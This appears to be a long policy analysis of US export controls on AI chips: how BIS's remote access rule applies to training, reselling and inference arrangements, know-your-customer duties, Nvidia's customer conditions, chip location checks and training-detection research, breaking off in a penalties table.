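A Chinese company can benefit from American chips without logging in to them. For example, it can pay a firm in Singapore to train a model, or license its chatbot to a phone company in Malaysia. The remote access rule applies to many such arrangements if they take enough computing power, because BIS worded it to include computing done "for" a covered company. The May 2025 policy statement applies to far fewer, because it covers only training, and only when someone knows that the model will serve a weapons program or military intelligence.

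| Arrangement | Does the policy statement call for a license? | Does the remote access rule require one above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore firm trains a model to order for a Chinese client | Only if the supplier knows the model is for weapons or military intelligence | Yes if the firm rents the chips, unclear if it owns them |
| An intermediary rents chips and resells access to a Chinese developer | Same condition, and the wording fits poorly | Yes, though perhaps not from the intermediary |
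| A data center abroad runs a Chinese company's chatbot for users outside China | No | Yes if the Chinese company is the customer, unclear if a local company has licensed the model |
| An American cloud runs a Chinese open-weight model for American customers | No | No in the United States, and probably not abroad |

### What "to or for" means

Section 744.24 counts the computing power that a data center provides "to or for" covered companies. Computing power is provided "to" a company that uses the chips itself, whether it rents them from the operator or through someone else. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also "looks through the direct customer". According to BIS's preamble to the rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, computing power is provided "for" a covered company when the data center's customer is from elsewhere but is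 "training SI models for" the company, "participating in the training" of such models, or "providing SI models to" it. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which US officials now write in place of AI under an executive order.)

Without this provision, a Chinese group could avoid the rule by reorganizing. Suppose ByteDance sold its model-training team to investors in Singapore and hired it back as a contractor. The team would no longer be part of a covered company, but it would still be using rented chips to do ByteDance's work. According to National Law Review, BIS was worried about "corporate restructurings or spinoffs" when it told suppliers to check who owns a data center's customers. Ownership checks wouldn't catch a genuine sale, but the provision would still apply because it covers work done "for" a covered company.

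A court would probably give weight to BIS's explanation, even though it isn't part of the regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court let judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own regulation if the wording is genuinely ambiguous, as "for" may well be. Suppliers have also known BIS's reading since the rule took effect, so they can't complain that they lacked notice, as they can about the 2023 rule.

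### A model made to order

Suppose a retailer in Hangzhou hires a Singapore firm with no Chinese owner to build an AI assistant for its online shoppers. The firm rents 1,000 H100s in Johor for two months, trains the model with its own engineers, and sends the retailer the parameters.

The policy statement describes this work fairly well, because BIS (2025) refers to training "for or on behalf of" companies headquartered in China. The description fits better if the firm owns its servers, since BIS's first example is a party that receives chips and will itself "conduct training". But the model is for shoppers, so the policy statement doesn't require a license.

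The remote access rule has no such condition. The 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, above the threshold of 12 million, and the firm is clearly "training SI models for" a covered company. If the operator in Johor knows about the contract, it needs a license to use the chips this way. A supplier that knows about the contract needs a license to send the operator more chips.

It's less clear what happens if the Singapore firm trains the same model in its own data center. There are two ways to read the rule:

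- **The owner's work counts.** The data center gives the firm's engineers access to computing power, and they use it for a Chinese company. BIS wanted to control who benefits from the chips, and the benefit to the retailer is the same whether the firm rents or owns them.
- **Only a customer's work counts.** Section 744.24 applies to a data center that is "providing access", and BIS explained "for" by describing remote access that a data center gives to a customer. A firm that uses its own machines has no such customer, and nobody else has access to them.

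The second reading fits the wording better, although the first fits BIS's purpose. A firm in Singapore would need a license for new chips anyway under the five-country requirement, so BIS could address the question through the license. It might not have that opportunity in Japan.

The words "providing SI models to" could have much wider effects. A Singapore developer might rent 5,000 H100s to build a translation model for hotels across Southeast Asia, then sell a copy of the finished model to a travel agency in Shenzhen. The developer would then be providing a model to a covered company. On a literal reading, all 5,000 chips, or 79 million TPP, would count for as long as the developer keeps renting them, even if the sale brings in one percent of its revenue. On a narrower reading, only the computing that the developer does for the agency would count, and there might be none.

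The narrower reading is more sensible, but it makes the phrase nearly redundant, since BIS had already mentioned training models "for" a covered company. WilmerHale describes the rule as applying when a customer "may be then training or providing AI models" to such a company, and doesn't specify what share of the customer's work this must be. The explanation, as Holland & Knight quotes it, doesn't set a minimum model size either. A developer that wants to sell in China might end its rental first, or keep the computing for Chinese sales on a separate cluster below the threshold.

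"Participating in the training" is just as open-ended. A Vietnamese firm might run an already trained model on 800 H100s, just over the threshold, to write practice problems and solutions for a Hangzhou developer's next model. The firm never touches the model in training, but it probably is participating, because its output is training material. Jones Day summarizes the rule more narrowly, as covering remote access used to train or supply models that "are provided to" companies from China and similar countries. Under that summary, it could matter whether the Hangzhou developer receives the new model or has it delivered directly to a client in Brazil. BIS's phrase "training SI models for" would apply either way.

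### An intermediary that resells access

A reseller rents computing power from a data center and sells it to its own customers. The policy statement fits this business even less well than an ordinary rental, because the reseller doesn't receive chips or train anything. BIS could answer that its first example covers shipments to "any party" and that the data center is the provider, but the weapons or intelligence condition would still apply.

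Under the remote access rule, the Chinese customer's access counts even if it comes through a reseller, because BIS refers to "direct or indirect access". The natural way to count is to include only the chips the reseller passes on to covered companies. If it rents 2,000 H100s and resells 600 of them to a developer in Hangzhou and the rest to Thai banks, the developer's share is 9.5 million TPP, below the threshold. But if a second reseller in the same data center supplies the same developer with another 400 chips, the developer has 1,000, and the data center is over the threshold even though neither reseller exceeds it alone.

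It is harder to say who has to apply for a license when a reseller changes customers. Suppose the reseller rents 1,000 H100s in Johor from an operator on a one-year contract. In June a Thai bank gives them up, and the reseller signs the Hangzhou developer without telling the operator. The operator still has the chips, but of the two companies only the reseller knows about the new customer.

BIS requires the data center's owner or operator, "or other party making the transfer", to get a license. The reseller arguably makes the transfer, since it alone decided to change the user. WilmerHale reads the requirement as applying to anyone "in possession of, or responsible for," the hardware. A reseller with exclusive control of several racks might be responsible for them, but one that buys hours from a shared pool probably isn't. BIS may not need to settle this to act against a dishonest reseller,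 because the EAR also prohibit causing someone else's violation and making misleading statements in connection with a transfer. A reseller that was never asked about its customers would be harder to penalize.

Some intermediaries sell model training as well as computing access. A developer can upload a few thousand examples to an online service, which runs the training and returns an adjusted model. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking whether an intermediary provides computing access or model-training services, and who ultimately benefits. The distinction between access and training hardly matters under the remote access rule, because if the customer is Chinese, access counts as computing "to" it and a training service counts as computing "for" it.

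### A Chinese chatbot with users outside China

If Alibaba rented 2,000 H100s in Johor to run a chatbot for users in Thailand and Brazil, the policy statement wouldn't apply, because the model would already be trained. The remote access rule would apply wherever the users were, because it depends on the computing power that the data center provides to Alibaba, in this case 31.7 million TPP. The license requirement would apply even if Alibaba left the chips idle.

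Alibaba also couldn't use the exception for recommender systems, because a chatbot writes text. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says the exception excludes any system that incorporates a model designed or used to generate new content. If ByteDance uses a language model to help rank videos, it probably loses the exception, even though users see only existing videos.

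Suppose a Malaysian phone company licenses Alibaba's model and rents the chips itself to answer its own subscribers' questions. Alibaba has no account with the data center and receives only a license fee. None of BIS's three descriptions fits, because the phone company isn't training a model for Alibaba and the model came from Alibaba rather than going to it. On this view, the computing is done for the phone company, and § 744.24 requires no license.

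BIS could read "for" more broadly if the phone company were little more than a front. Alibaba might set the prices, keep most of the revenue, decide when to update the model and put its own brand on the service. The data center would then do much the same work as when Alibaba rented the chips itself. BIS hasn't said which of these facts would matter most, but a license fee alone doesn't seem to be enough. BIS has a better argument if the phone company also sends its subscribers' conversations back to Alibaba as training data, because the phone company may then be "participating in the training" of Alibaba's next model.

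### A Chinese model on an American cloud

Several Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download the models and run them without the developer's help. These open-weight models are widely used in the West. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, according to National Law Review. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all companies, but many American businesses clearly send work to Chinese models.

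Neither the BIS policy statement nor the remote access rule would require a license for an American cloud company to download Kimi K3, from the Beijing developer Moonshot, and run it in Virginia for law firms in Texas. The policy statement covers only training for Chinese companies, although BIS mentioned inference in its press release of May 2025. The remote access rule covers only data centers abroad.

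The cloud company could also run the model on 2,000 H100s in Ireland for the same customers. The remote access rule applies to Irish data centers, so the answer depends on whether the access is "to or for" Moonshot. Moonshot has no access to the chips, and the cloud company is running the model for itself and its customers, as it could even if Moonshot went out of business. A license therefore seems unnecessary, even though the model is Chinese. If Moonshot hired the cloud company to run its official service, Moonshot would be the customer, and the 2,000 chips would count if they were in Ireland but not if they were in Virginia.

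A developer can adapt a Chinese model without training one for a Chinese company. The developers of SEA-LION, Singapore's best-known national model, now build it on Alibaba's Qwen3, National Law Review reports, but they are training it for Southeast Asian users, not for Alibaba. The case is less clear if such developers publish their model and Alibaba downloads it. A literal reading of BIS's wording could count this as "providing SI models to" a covered company. Every open-weight developer outside the United States would then be a potential problem for the data center it uses, which BIS probably didn't intend. The more natural reading is that a developer provides a model to a company when it deals with that company, but BIS would do well to confirm this.

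### When an American needs a license to help

An American engineer at the Singapore firm doesn't ship any chips, so § 744.24 doesn't govern her work directly. The older control on US persons can govern it, even if she trains the model on Chinese chips.

The control covers almost any kind of help. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) lists shipping, transmitting, arranging for someone else to ship, and performing a contract as examples of "support". Writing the training code would count, and negotiating the chip rental might too.

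Under the policy statement, the engineer needs a license only if she knows both that her work "will be used for or may assist" training for a covered company and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The first is easy to show because her client's name is on the contract, but the second is much harder to show. It's not enough that the client is Chinese, that it also sells to the army, or that the model is powerful enough to be useful to spies.

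Lawyers describe this requirement differently. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* treats training for a Chinese company as a red flag in itself, so an engineer with a Chinese client would have to find out what the model was for before continuing. National Law Review says the control applies when someone knows, or has reason to know, that the training is for weapons or military intelligence, so an ordinary commercial contract wouldn't call for an investigation. The second description is closer to the policy statement, which doesn't list training for a Chinese company among the red flags. A careful employer might still follow the first, since asking the client a few questions takes little effort.

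Suppose the client is a mapping company in Hangzhou, and the engineer finds that the client's training data includes thousands of aerial photographs of warships, labeled by class. The photographs alone don't prove that the model is for military intelligence, because the client might be working for a shipping insurer or for a part of the navy the control doesn't cover. But if the client won't say who wants the model, BIS could use the photographs and the refusal together as evidence that the engineer was aware of a high probability that it was for military intelligence. An email naming the Intelligence Bureau would be far better evidence.

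BIS dropped the military-intelligence condition for chips in November 2026, but the law firms that summarized the rule don't mention a similar change for US persons. So an American engineer can apparently help a Hangzhou developer train a commercial model on 10,000 H100s without a license for her own work. She has to stop if she knows the data center needed a license for those chips and didn't get one, because the EAR prohibit using or servicing items involved in a violation.

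### Sending the finished model to China

A finished model is a file. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 200 gigabytes, which a company with a one-gigabit connection can send from Singapore to Hangzhou in about half an hour. BIS once controlled such files through the AI Diffusion Rule, which created classification 4E091 for model weights (another name for parameters) and required a license to export them anywhere in the world.

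The control also covered models trained abroad. Under a special foreign direct product rule, model weights were subject to the EAR if they were trained on chips subject to the EAR. The Singapore firm could therefore have needed an American license to send its model to Hangzhou, even if no American was involved in the training.

In practice few models would have met the conditions. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that 4E091 began at 10²⁶ training operations, and that in January 2025 BIS didn't think any existing model qualified. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need

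10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 7,900 years. The 757 H100s that a Chinese customer can rent from one data center without exceeding the threshold would take more than ten years, and 10,000 would take about nine and a half months. A made-to-order shopping assistant would have been far too small.

BIS also excluded published weights and any unpublished model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one, so the control would have covered less as open-weight developers trained larger models. It didn't cover an unpublished model built on published weights either, if the additional training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

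BIS had never enforced 4E091, its control on model weights, but National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that officials could still revive it without writing a new rule or giving notice. In November BIS removed both 4E091 and the special foreign direct product rule, National Law Review reports. To control weights themselves, officials now have to write a new rule or find another basis.

Without that special rule, weights that a foreign firm trains abroad are probably not subject to the EAR. BIS could argue under the older foreign direct product rules that a model is the direct product of a data center full of American equipment. But it wrote a separate rule for weights in 2025, which suggests it didn't think the older ones were enough. If the EAR don't apply to the weights, the Singapore firm doesn't need an American license to send them to China, even to a company on the Entity List.

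Several other measures may still stop the firm, mostly by way of the chips or the people involved:

- **The license for the chips.** The remote access rule may require a license before the training starts. If nobody finds out about the Chinese client until the model is finished, the rule can affect the next shipment of chips but can't bring back the file.
- **Conditions in a license.** BIS's conditions for licensing H200-class chips to China include commitments by cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on those chips, according to National Law Review. BIS could put a similar promise into a license for a data center in Johor. It can't do so for chips that reached the data center without a license.
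- **The control on US persons.** An American at the firm can't knowingly help deliver a model to Chinese military intelligence, even if the EAR don't apply to the model itself.
- **The Entity List.** Listing the firm, as BIS threatened in May 2025, would cut off its American supplies but wouldn't make sending the model illegal.

BIS has more power over models trained in the United States, because the EAR apply to unpublished American technology wherever it goes. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic required licenses for foreign access to two named models and, according to National Law Review, relied on ECRA and the military-intelligence controls. BIS could send a similar letter to an American developer that planned to deliver a model to a Chinese client. A Singapore firm with no American staff and its own model could argue that BIS has no jurisdiction over the model, but doing so could put its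 future chip supply at risk.

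## Can suppliers and data centers tell who is using the chips, and for what?

A data center operator in Johor normally knows which company signed a rental contract and how many chips it has rented. The operator may not know who owns the company, whether the company is working for someone else, or what kind of model it is training. The chip supplier usually knows even less because it never deals with the renter. Under the remote access rule, BIS expects suppliers to ask data centers about their customers, and it counts a data center's refusal to answer against the supplier. Technical tools can show where a chip is and roughly what kind of work it is doing, but not who has rented it.

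### What a supplier has to find out

Under a BIS note to § 744.24, a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide" information about the data center's own know-your-customer checks, as quoted by National Law Review. These checks are the steps a seller takes to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. A company that sells servers to an operator in Johor therefore needs to find out how the operator screened its tenants and be able to give BIS that information.

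Operators also have to check who owns their customers. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as asking whether any customer is under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Because indirect ownership counts, if a tenant belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company that belongs to a group in Hangzhou, the operator has to trace the ownership to Hangzhou.

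The quoted wording sets no minimum shareholding, so an operator may have to collect more information than it needs to apply the license requirement. Suppose Singaporean founders own 85 percent of a start-up in Singapore and a Beijing investment fund owns the rest. The start-up isn't a covered company, but on a literal reading BIS still expects the operator to find out about the fund. The fund could also matter more than its 15 percent stake suggests, for instance if it can appoint most of the directors. Holland & Knight thinks BIS interprets "ultimate parent" broadly, to include control as well as ownership.

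Tracing the owners still isn't enough. WilmerHale says suppliers need to look into "more attenuated customers", because a tenant with no Chinese owner may be training models for a Chinese company. Company registers don't list contracts for that work, so the operator has to ask the tenant about its clients and often has to trust the answer.

### Why a refusal counts as knowledge

BIS can penalize a supplier under § 744.24 only if the supplier had knowledge of the restricted use. If ignorance were always a defense, both the supplier and the data center operator would benefit from not discussing how the chips are used. In May 2025, BIS said that a customer's refusal to give an assurance might be a red flag. BIS now says that if a data center won't or can't provide enough information, that is a red flag that "presumptively" gives the supplier knowledge, unless the supplier resolves it before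 going ahead.

Suppose an operator with 5,000 H100s says its contracts are confidential. The supplier can propose that an independent auditor read them and report only how much computing power covered companies have. If the auditor finds none, the supplier has a good basis for shipping. If the operator refuses the audit, the supplier can apply for a license or give up the sale. BIS's wording includes data centers that are "unable" to answer, so it applies equally to an operator that never asked its tenants who owned them and one that is hiding the answer.

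It's less clear what happens if the supplier ships anyway and the operator turns out to have no Chinese tenants. The supplier would be presumed to have known about tenants that didn't exist. BIS could argue that a high probability of Chinese tenants was enough to require a license, but it would be an odd case to bring.

The presumption doesn't help much when an operator lies convincingly. If the operator gives the supplier a complete and plausible but false list of tenants, it has answered the question, and the supplier may have no reason to doubt the list. The operator would be violating the EAR's ban on misleading statements, but BIS would have to discover the lie to enforce the ban.

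### One sale, from Nvidia to a renter

Suppose Nvidia sells 4,000 B200s to a server maker, which builds them into 500 servers for an operator in Johor. A Singapore company rents 1,000 of the chips to train a model for a client in Hangzhou.

| Company | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Which server maker bought the chips, and the data center that the server maker named | Whether the servers went there |
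| Server maker | The operator, the delivery address and the number of servers | Who the operator's tenants are |
| Operator | Who signed the rental contract, who pays, and how many chips the tenant has | Who ultimately owns the tenant, and who its clients are |
| Singapore company | Who the model is for | What the client will eventually do with it |

Nvidia can lose track of its chips once they reach a server maker. In 2026, two senators wrote to the Commerce Secretary after revelations that servers from the American company Super Micro had been smuggled to China. Nvidia said it hadn't known about the scheme, but the senators disputed that, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. If Nvidia didn't know which country the servers were in, it couldn't have known who was using them.

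The owner of a data center building may also not know who is using the chips. In a colocation arrangement, the owner may have no contract with any of the users, so a supplier has to get the tenant list from the company that owns the servers.

The Singapore company then tells the operator about its clients, the operator tells the server maker, and the server maker tells Nvidia. All of them want the sale to go ahead, and each has less chance to check the information than the one before. If the Singapore company conceals the client in Hangzhou, the others can check conscientiously and still pass on false information.

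An operator's answers also go out of date when it signs new tenants. An article in National Law Review (2026) advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures can identify when the use of the chips changes after delivery. An operator that wants more chips will have to answer the questions again, but one that has stopped expanding may not have to.

BIS gets some information of its own from the monthly reports on shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries that need a separate license. According to the same article, exporters must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, the quantity and the TPP. BIS could use these reports to estimate how much computing power Oracle has in Johor. The reports probably won't show who rents that power, because the EAR define an end user as someone who receives the item.

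### Nvidia's 51 percent condition

The public learned from a Financial Times report, based on five unnamed sources, that Nvidia requires cloud providers to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. Nvidia's sales representatives and regional managers began passing on the condition verbally in the summer, and it applies worldwide but only to future contracts, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, a story from the news agency AFP.

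The condition could give operators better information about their customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, operators now have to track how much of their business comes from Chinese companies, which requires identifying those companies.

But it's unclear what the 51 percent measures. AFP refers to services, while TechRadar refers to revenue in one place and services in another. Suppose an operator rents 6,000 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese developer at $1.60 an hour each and the rest to other customers at $2.60. The Chinese developer provides $9,600 of the operator's $20,000 in hourly revenue, or 48 percent, so the operator meets the condition if it concerns revenue. But the developer has 60 percent of the computing power, so the operator fails BIS's over-half test.

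Nvidia doesn't seem to have put the condition in writing, which makes it hard for an operator to show that it has complied. But Nvidia can refuse to sell chips without proving anything to a judge. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half this year. A Singapore cloud provider said strict enforcement of the 51 percent condition would "definitely hurt business", because it was hard to find enough international customers outside America. An operator in that position also has a reason not to check too closely who owns its tenants.

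### The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a more direct way to identify cloud customers. The draft rule relied on two executive orders and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Because this legal basis differed from that of the remote access rule, officials wouldn't have had to treat a rental as a transfer of chips.

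American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers when they opened an account and while they kept it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duty, according to Baker Botts, a law firm. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that someone could use for malicious cyber activity. They could have adapted the identity checks to their own risks, but according to National Law Review, they would still have had to collect identifying information about account holders and their beneficial owners, among other minimum requirements.

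The Department of Commerce defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. That definition is more precise than BIS's wording in the remote access rule, but it is for identifying the people behind a customer, not for deciding whether the customer is a covered company. If five founders each own 20 percent of a Hangzhou developer, none of them is a beneficial owner by shareholding, so the provider has to decide whether any of them has substantial control. The remote access rule covers the developer because it is headquartered in China.

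The proposal covered American data centers, which the remote access rule doesn't. An operator in Virginia that rented 10,000 H100s to a developer in Hangzhou would have had to identify the developer and might have had to report its training run. The operator could still have rented out the chips, since the proposal didn't require a license. A Malaysian company renting out its own servers would have had no duties under the proposal.

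Cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the cost and the loss of privacy, and warned that foreign customers would move to providers that asked fewer questions. That warning is weaker for advanced chips now that BIS expects suppliers to question data centers worldwide. The critics also objected to training reports, arguing that providers often can't tell what a customer is training without looking into its work. This objection is stronger, because a provider that rents out whole servers may see only that the chips are busy.

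In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had called for reports on training. He left in place his own January 2021 order, which called for the identity checks. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule, so the checks remain a proposal.

### What an operator can see without reading a customer's data

An operator knows how many chips a customer has reserved and for how long, because it bills for them. Without opening the customer's files, it can also measure how much electricity each server draws and how much data moves between the servers and in and out of the building.

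The number of chip-hours puts a rough ceiling on what the customer could have trained. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 60 days gets 1.44 million chip-hours. At 400 trillion operations a second, that comes to

1.44 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a third of what the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs. The customer therefore probably didn't train that model from scratch on these chips, though it could have adjusted an existing one or done part of the work elsewhere.

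Network traffic also gives clues about whether the chips are training a model or running one. In a large training run, traffic between the servers comes in regular bursts, day and night. A chatbot's servers receive many small requests from outside, usually fewer while its users are asleep.

These clues matter less than they would have under the May 2025 policy statement, because the remote access rule covers inference as well as training. The kind of work still matters for the recommender system exception, and it would also matter if BIS granted a license for inference but not for training.

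### How well can signals distinguish training from inference?

Recent research suggests that the current flowing to a single chip can reveal whether it is being used for training, inference or other computing. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current to an Nvidia H200 with a probe that took ten million readings a second. He recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the traces into the three categories with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. Training was especially easy to recognize because it includes a step that adjusts the model's parameters, which inference does not.

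An outside inspector could use this method without relying on the chip's own reports, which Gargiulo warns an operator could falsify. But someone would have to install and protect the probes, and a test on one chip doesn't show how well the method would work in a building with thousands.

Even 97 percent accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose an inspector takes one reading from each of 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are training runs. If the classifier is wrong 3 percent of the time for every kind of job, it will correctly flag about 19 training runs and wrongly flag about 29 other jobs. Large training runs last for weeks, so the inspector could take more readings, but that wouldn't help if the classifier kept making the same mistake about an unusual model.

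Using measurements that chips and servers already collect may add less overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that learned from more than 1,400 labeled records, covering over 100 hours of computing, from 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 of other kinds. The researchers had disguised 59 of the training workloads as something else, which made the test harder than one with only ordinary jobs. The paper contrasts its approach with WAVE, another 2026 method, which identified inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. WAVE's measurements add an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours, which no commercial data center would accept for routine monitoring.

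Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that classifiers depend on the two leaving different patterns, and that these patterns may grow more alike as developers use more computing to run models and adapt finished ones. Reinforcement learning already combines training and inference.

The exception for recommender systems requires distinguishing between kinds of inference, which Gargiulo's categories also don't do. If ByteDance says that a group of chips only ranks videos, a power reading that correctly identifies inference doesn't show whether the chips are also generating captions. Power readings can't show whom a model is for, because a shopping assistant for a retailer in Hangzhou could produce the same trace as one for a retailer in Bangkok.

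### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location checks are meant to detect smuggled chips. They use the time light takes to travel through optical fiber, about one millisecond for every 200 km. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay shows the greatest distance it could be from the server.

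If the answer takes 10 milliseconds to come back, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way. The chip is therefore no more than

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

from the landmark. It is usually a good deal closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays of its own.

If a chip responds to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it isn't in mainland China. Even Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a response from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A slow response is harder to interpret, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds could be in Shanghai or on a congested network in Johor. An inspector would then have to try again, use other landmarks, or visit.

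The checks have to be more precise near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China. That may require a landmark very close to the data center.

A location check doesn't show who is using a chip. If a developer in Hangzhou rents a chip that stays in Johor, the chip still responds to the landmark server in Singapore within one millisecond, which correctly places it no more than 100 km away. The result would be the same if a Malaysian bank were renting it.

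Measuring the delay to the person who logs in wouldn't solve the problem either, because whether a company is covered doesn't depend on where its engineers are. An engineer in Singapore could work for ByteDance, which is covered, and an engineer in Shanghai could work for a German carmaker, which might not be.

Location checks give inspectors a more reliable count of the chips in a data center. That helps with BIS's over-half test, because calculating a tenant's share requires knowing the total.

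### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, but it hadn't become law by early December 2026, according to Eastland. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

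The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, not all of which rely on signals. The options in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include periodic audits at the data center, certifications by American-headquartered companies that control the chips, and location checks through a landmark server. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the department could address it by requiring short-notice visits.

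The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's technical staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and said Nvidia put nothing in writing, so this is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's decision later that month to require some customers to use its own location software is much better evidence that tracking is feasible.

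Tracking can't disable a chip, so a server keeps working even if a landmark shows that it has moved to Shanghai. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose operating licenses next year, which each advanced chip would have to verify before connecting. Officials could also gain some power over rentals by refusing to renew the license of an operator that secretly served Chinese companies, but they would first have to find out about those customers.

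### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service for data centers, now called Fleet Intelligence, which it described as a way to watch performance, temperature and power use. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server sends measurements to the company's cloud, and the service uses cryptographic checks to confirm the integrity of the chips.

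On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialize in AI to use the software, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if all 100,000 were B200s, they would amount to little more than 1 percent of the about 20 million H100-equivalents that King estimates were sold from 2022 to 2025.

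The program runs on machines the operator controls, so an operator could switch it off, though Nvidia should notice when the reports stop. A greater limitation for rented computing is that the program checks the chips without identifying the tenants, so Nvidia would still need the operator's customer records to find out who is renting the chips.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Identity checks cost little compared with the rentals that matter most. A customer that rents 758 H100s for a year pays about $10.6 million at $1.60 per chip per hour, the price reported for Tencent's deal with Oracle. An operator can afford to have a lawyer trace that customer's owners and ask about its clients.

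Checking hundreds of small customers takes more work per chip than checking a few large ones. Suppose 12 large tenants rent 4,400 of an operator's 5,000 H100s, and 200 small ones share the other 600. Once the operator confirms that the large tenants neither belong to Chinese groups nor work for them, it knows the data center is below the threshold, because even if every small tenant were Chinese, their 600 H100s would total only 9.5 million TPP. The operator should still ask the small tenants, since BIS's wording covers "any data center customers", but it can reasonably focus on the large ones.

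The cost of location checks is harder to judge. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need 10 more employees and $12 million through 2031. It also says that the bill's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million in a year, but the estimate leaves out anything companies must do to get or keep an export license. Those requirements could include most of the work of building and running the trackers. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found signal checks to be the cheapest option in the bill.

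The benefit against smuggling could be large. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally but reportedly went for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar. Extra paperwork won't deter a smuggler who can make more than $2 million on a rack, but the smuggler may have trouble finding an operator willing to explain why its servers have stopped responding.

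Questions about a customer's clients reveal much more about its business than a location check, which reveals little. A chip supplier can learn from a tenant list which companies are building AI systems and how much computing they have, and might use that information in its own dealings with them. An independent auditor can limit this risk by reporting totals instead of names.

Monitoring how customers use the chips is the most intrusive option, even if nobody reads their data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites earlier research in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cables revealed the structure of the neural network it was running. A developer may consider that structure a trade secret. An inspector checking only whether a job is training could therefore also learn something about the model's design, unless the equipment discards the raw readings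 and reports only the type of job.

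## What has enforcement achieved so far, and with what resources?

Since 2025, federal prosecutors have brought a series of cases over smuggled AI chips, but no public case has yet penalized a company solely for renting out chips. The remote access rule took effect only on 19 November 2026, so the smuggling cases are the best available guide to how the government might enforce it.

### Which penalties can hurt a foreign data center?

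A person who willfully violates the EAR faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving willfulness. Since January 2025 the maximum has been $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

BIS's penalty guidelines set a starting point that depends on how serious the violation was and whether the company reported itself. For an unlawful sale of servers worth $100 million, the starting points are:

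| | The company reports itself | BIS finds out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | Up to $50 million | Up to $100 million |
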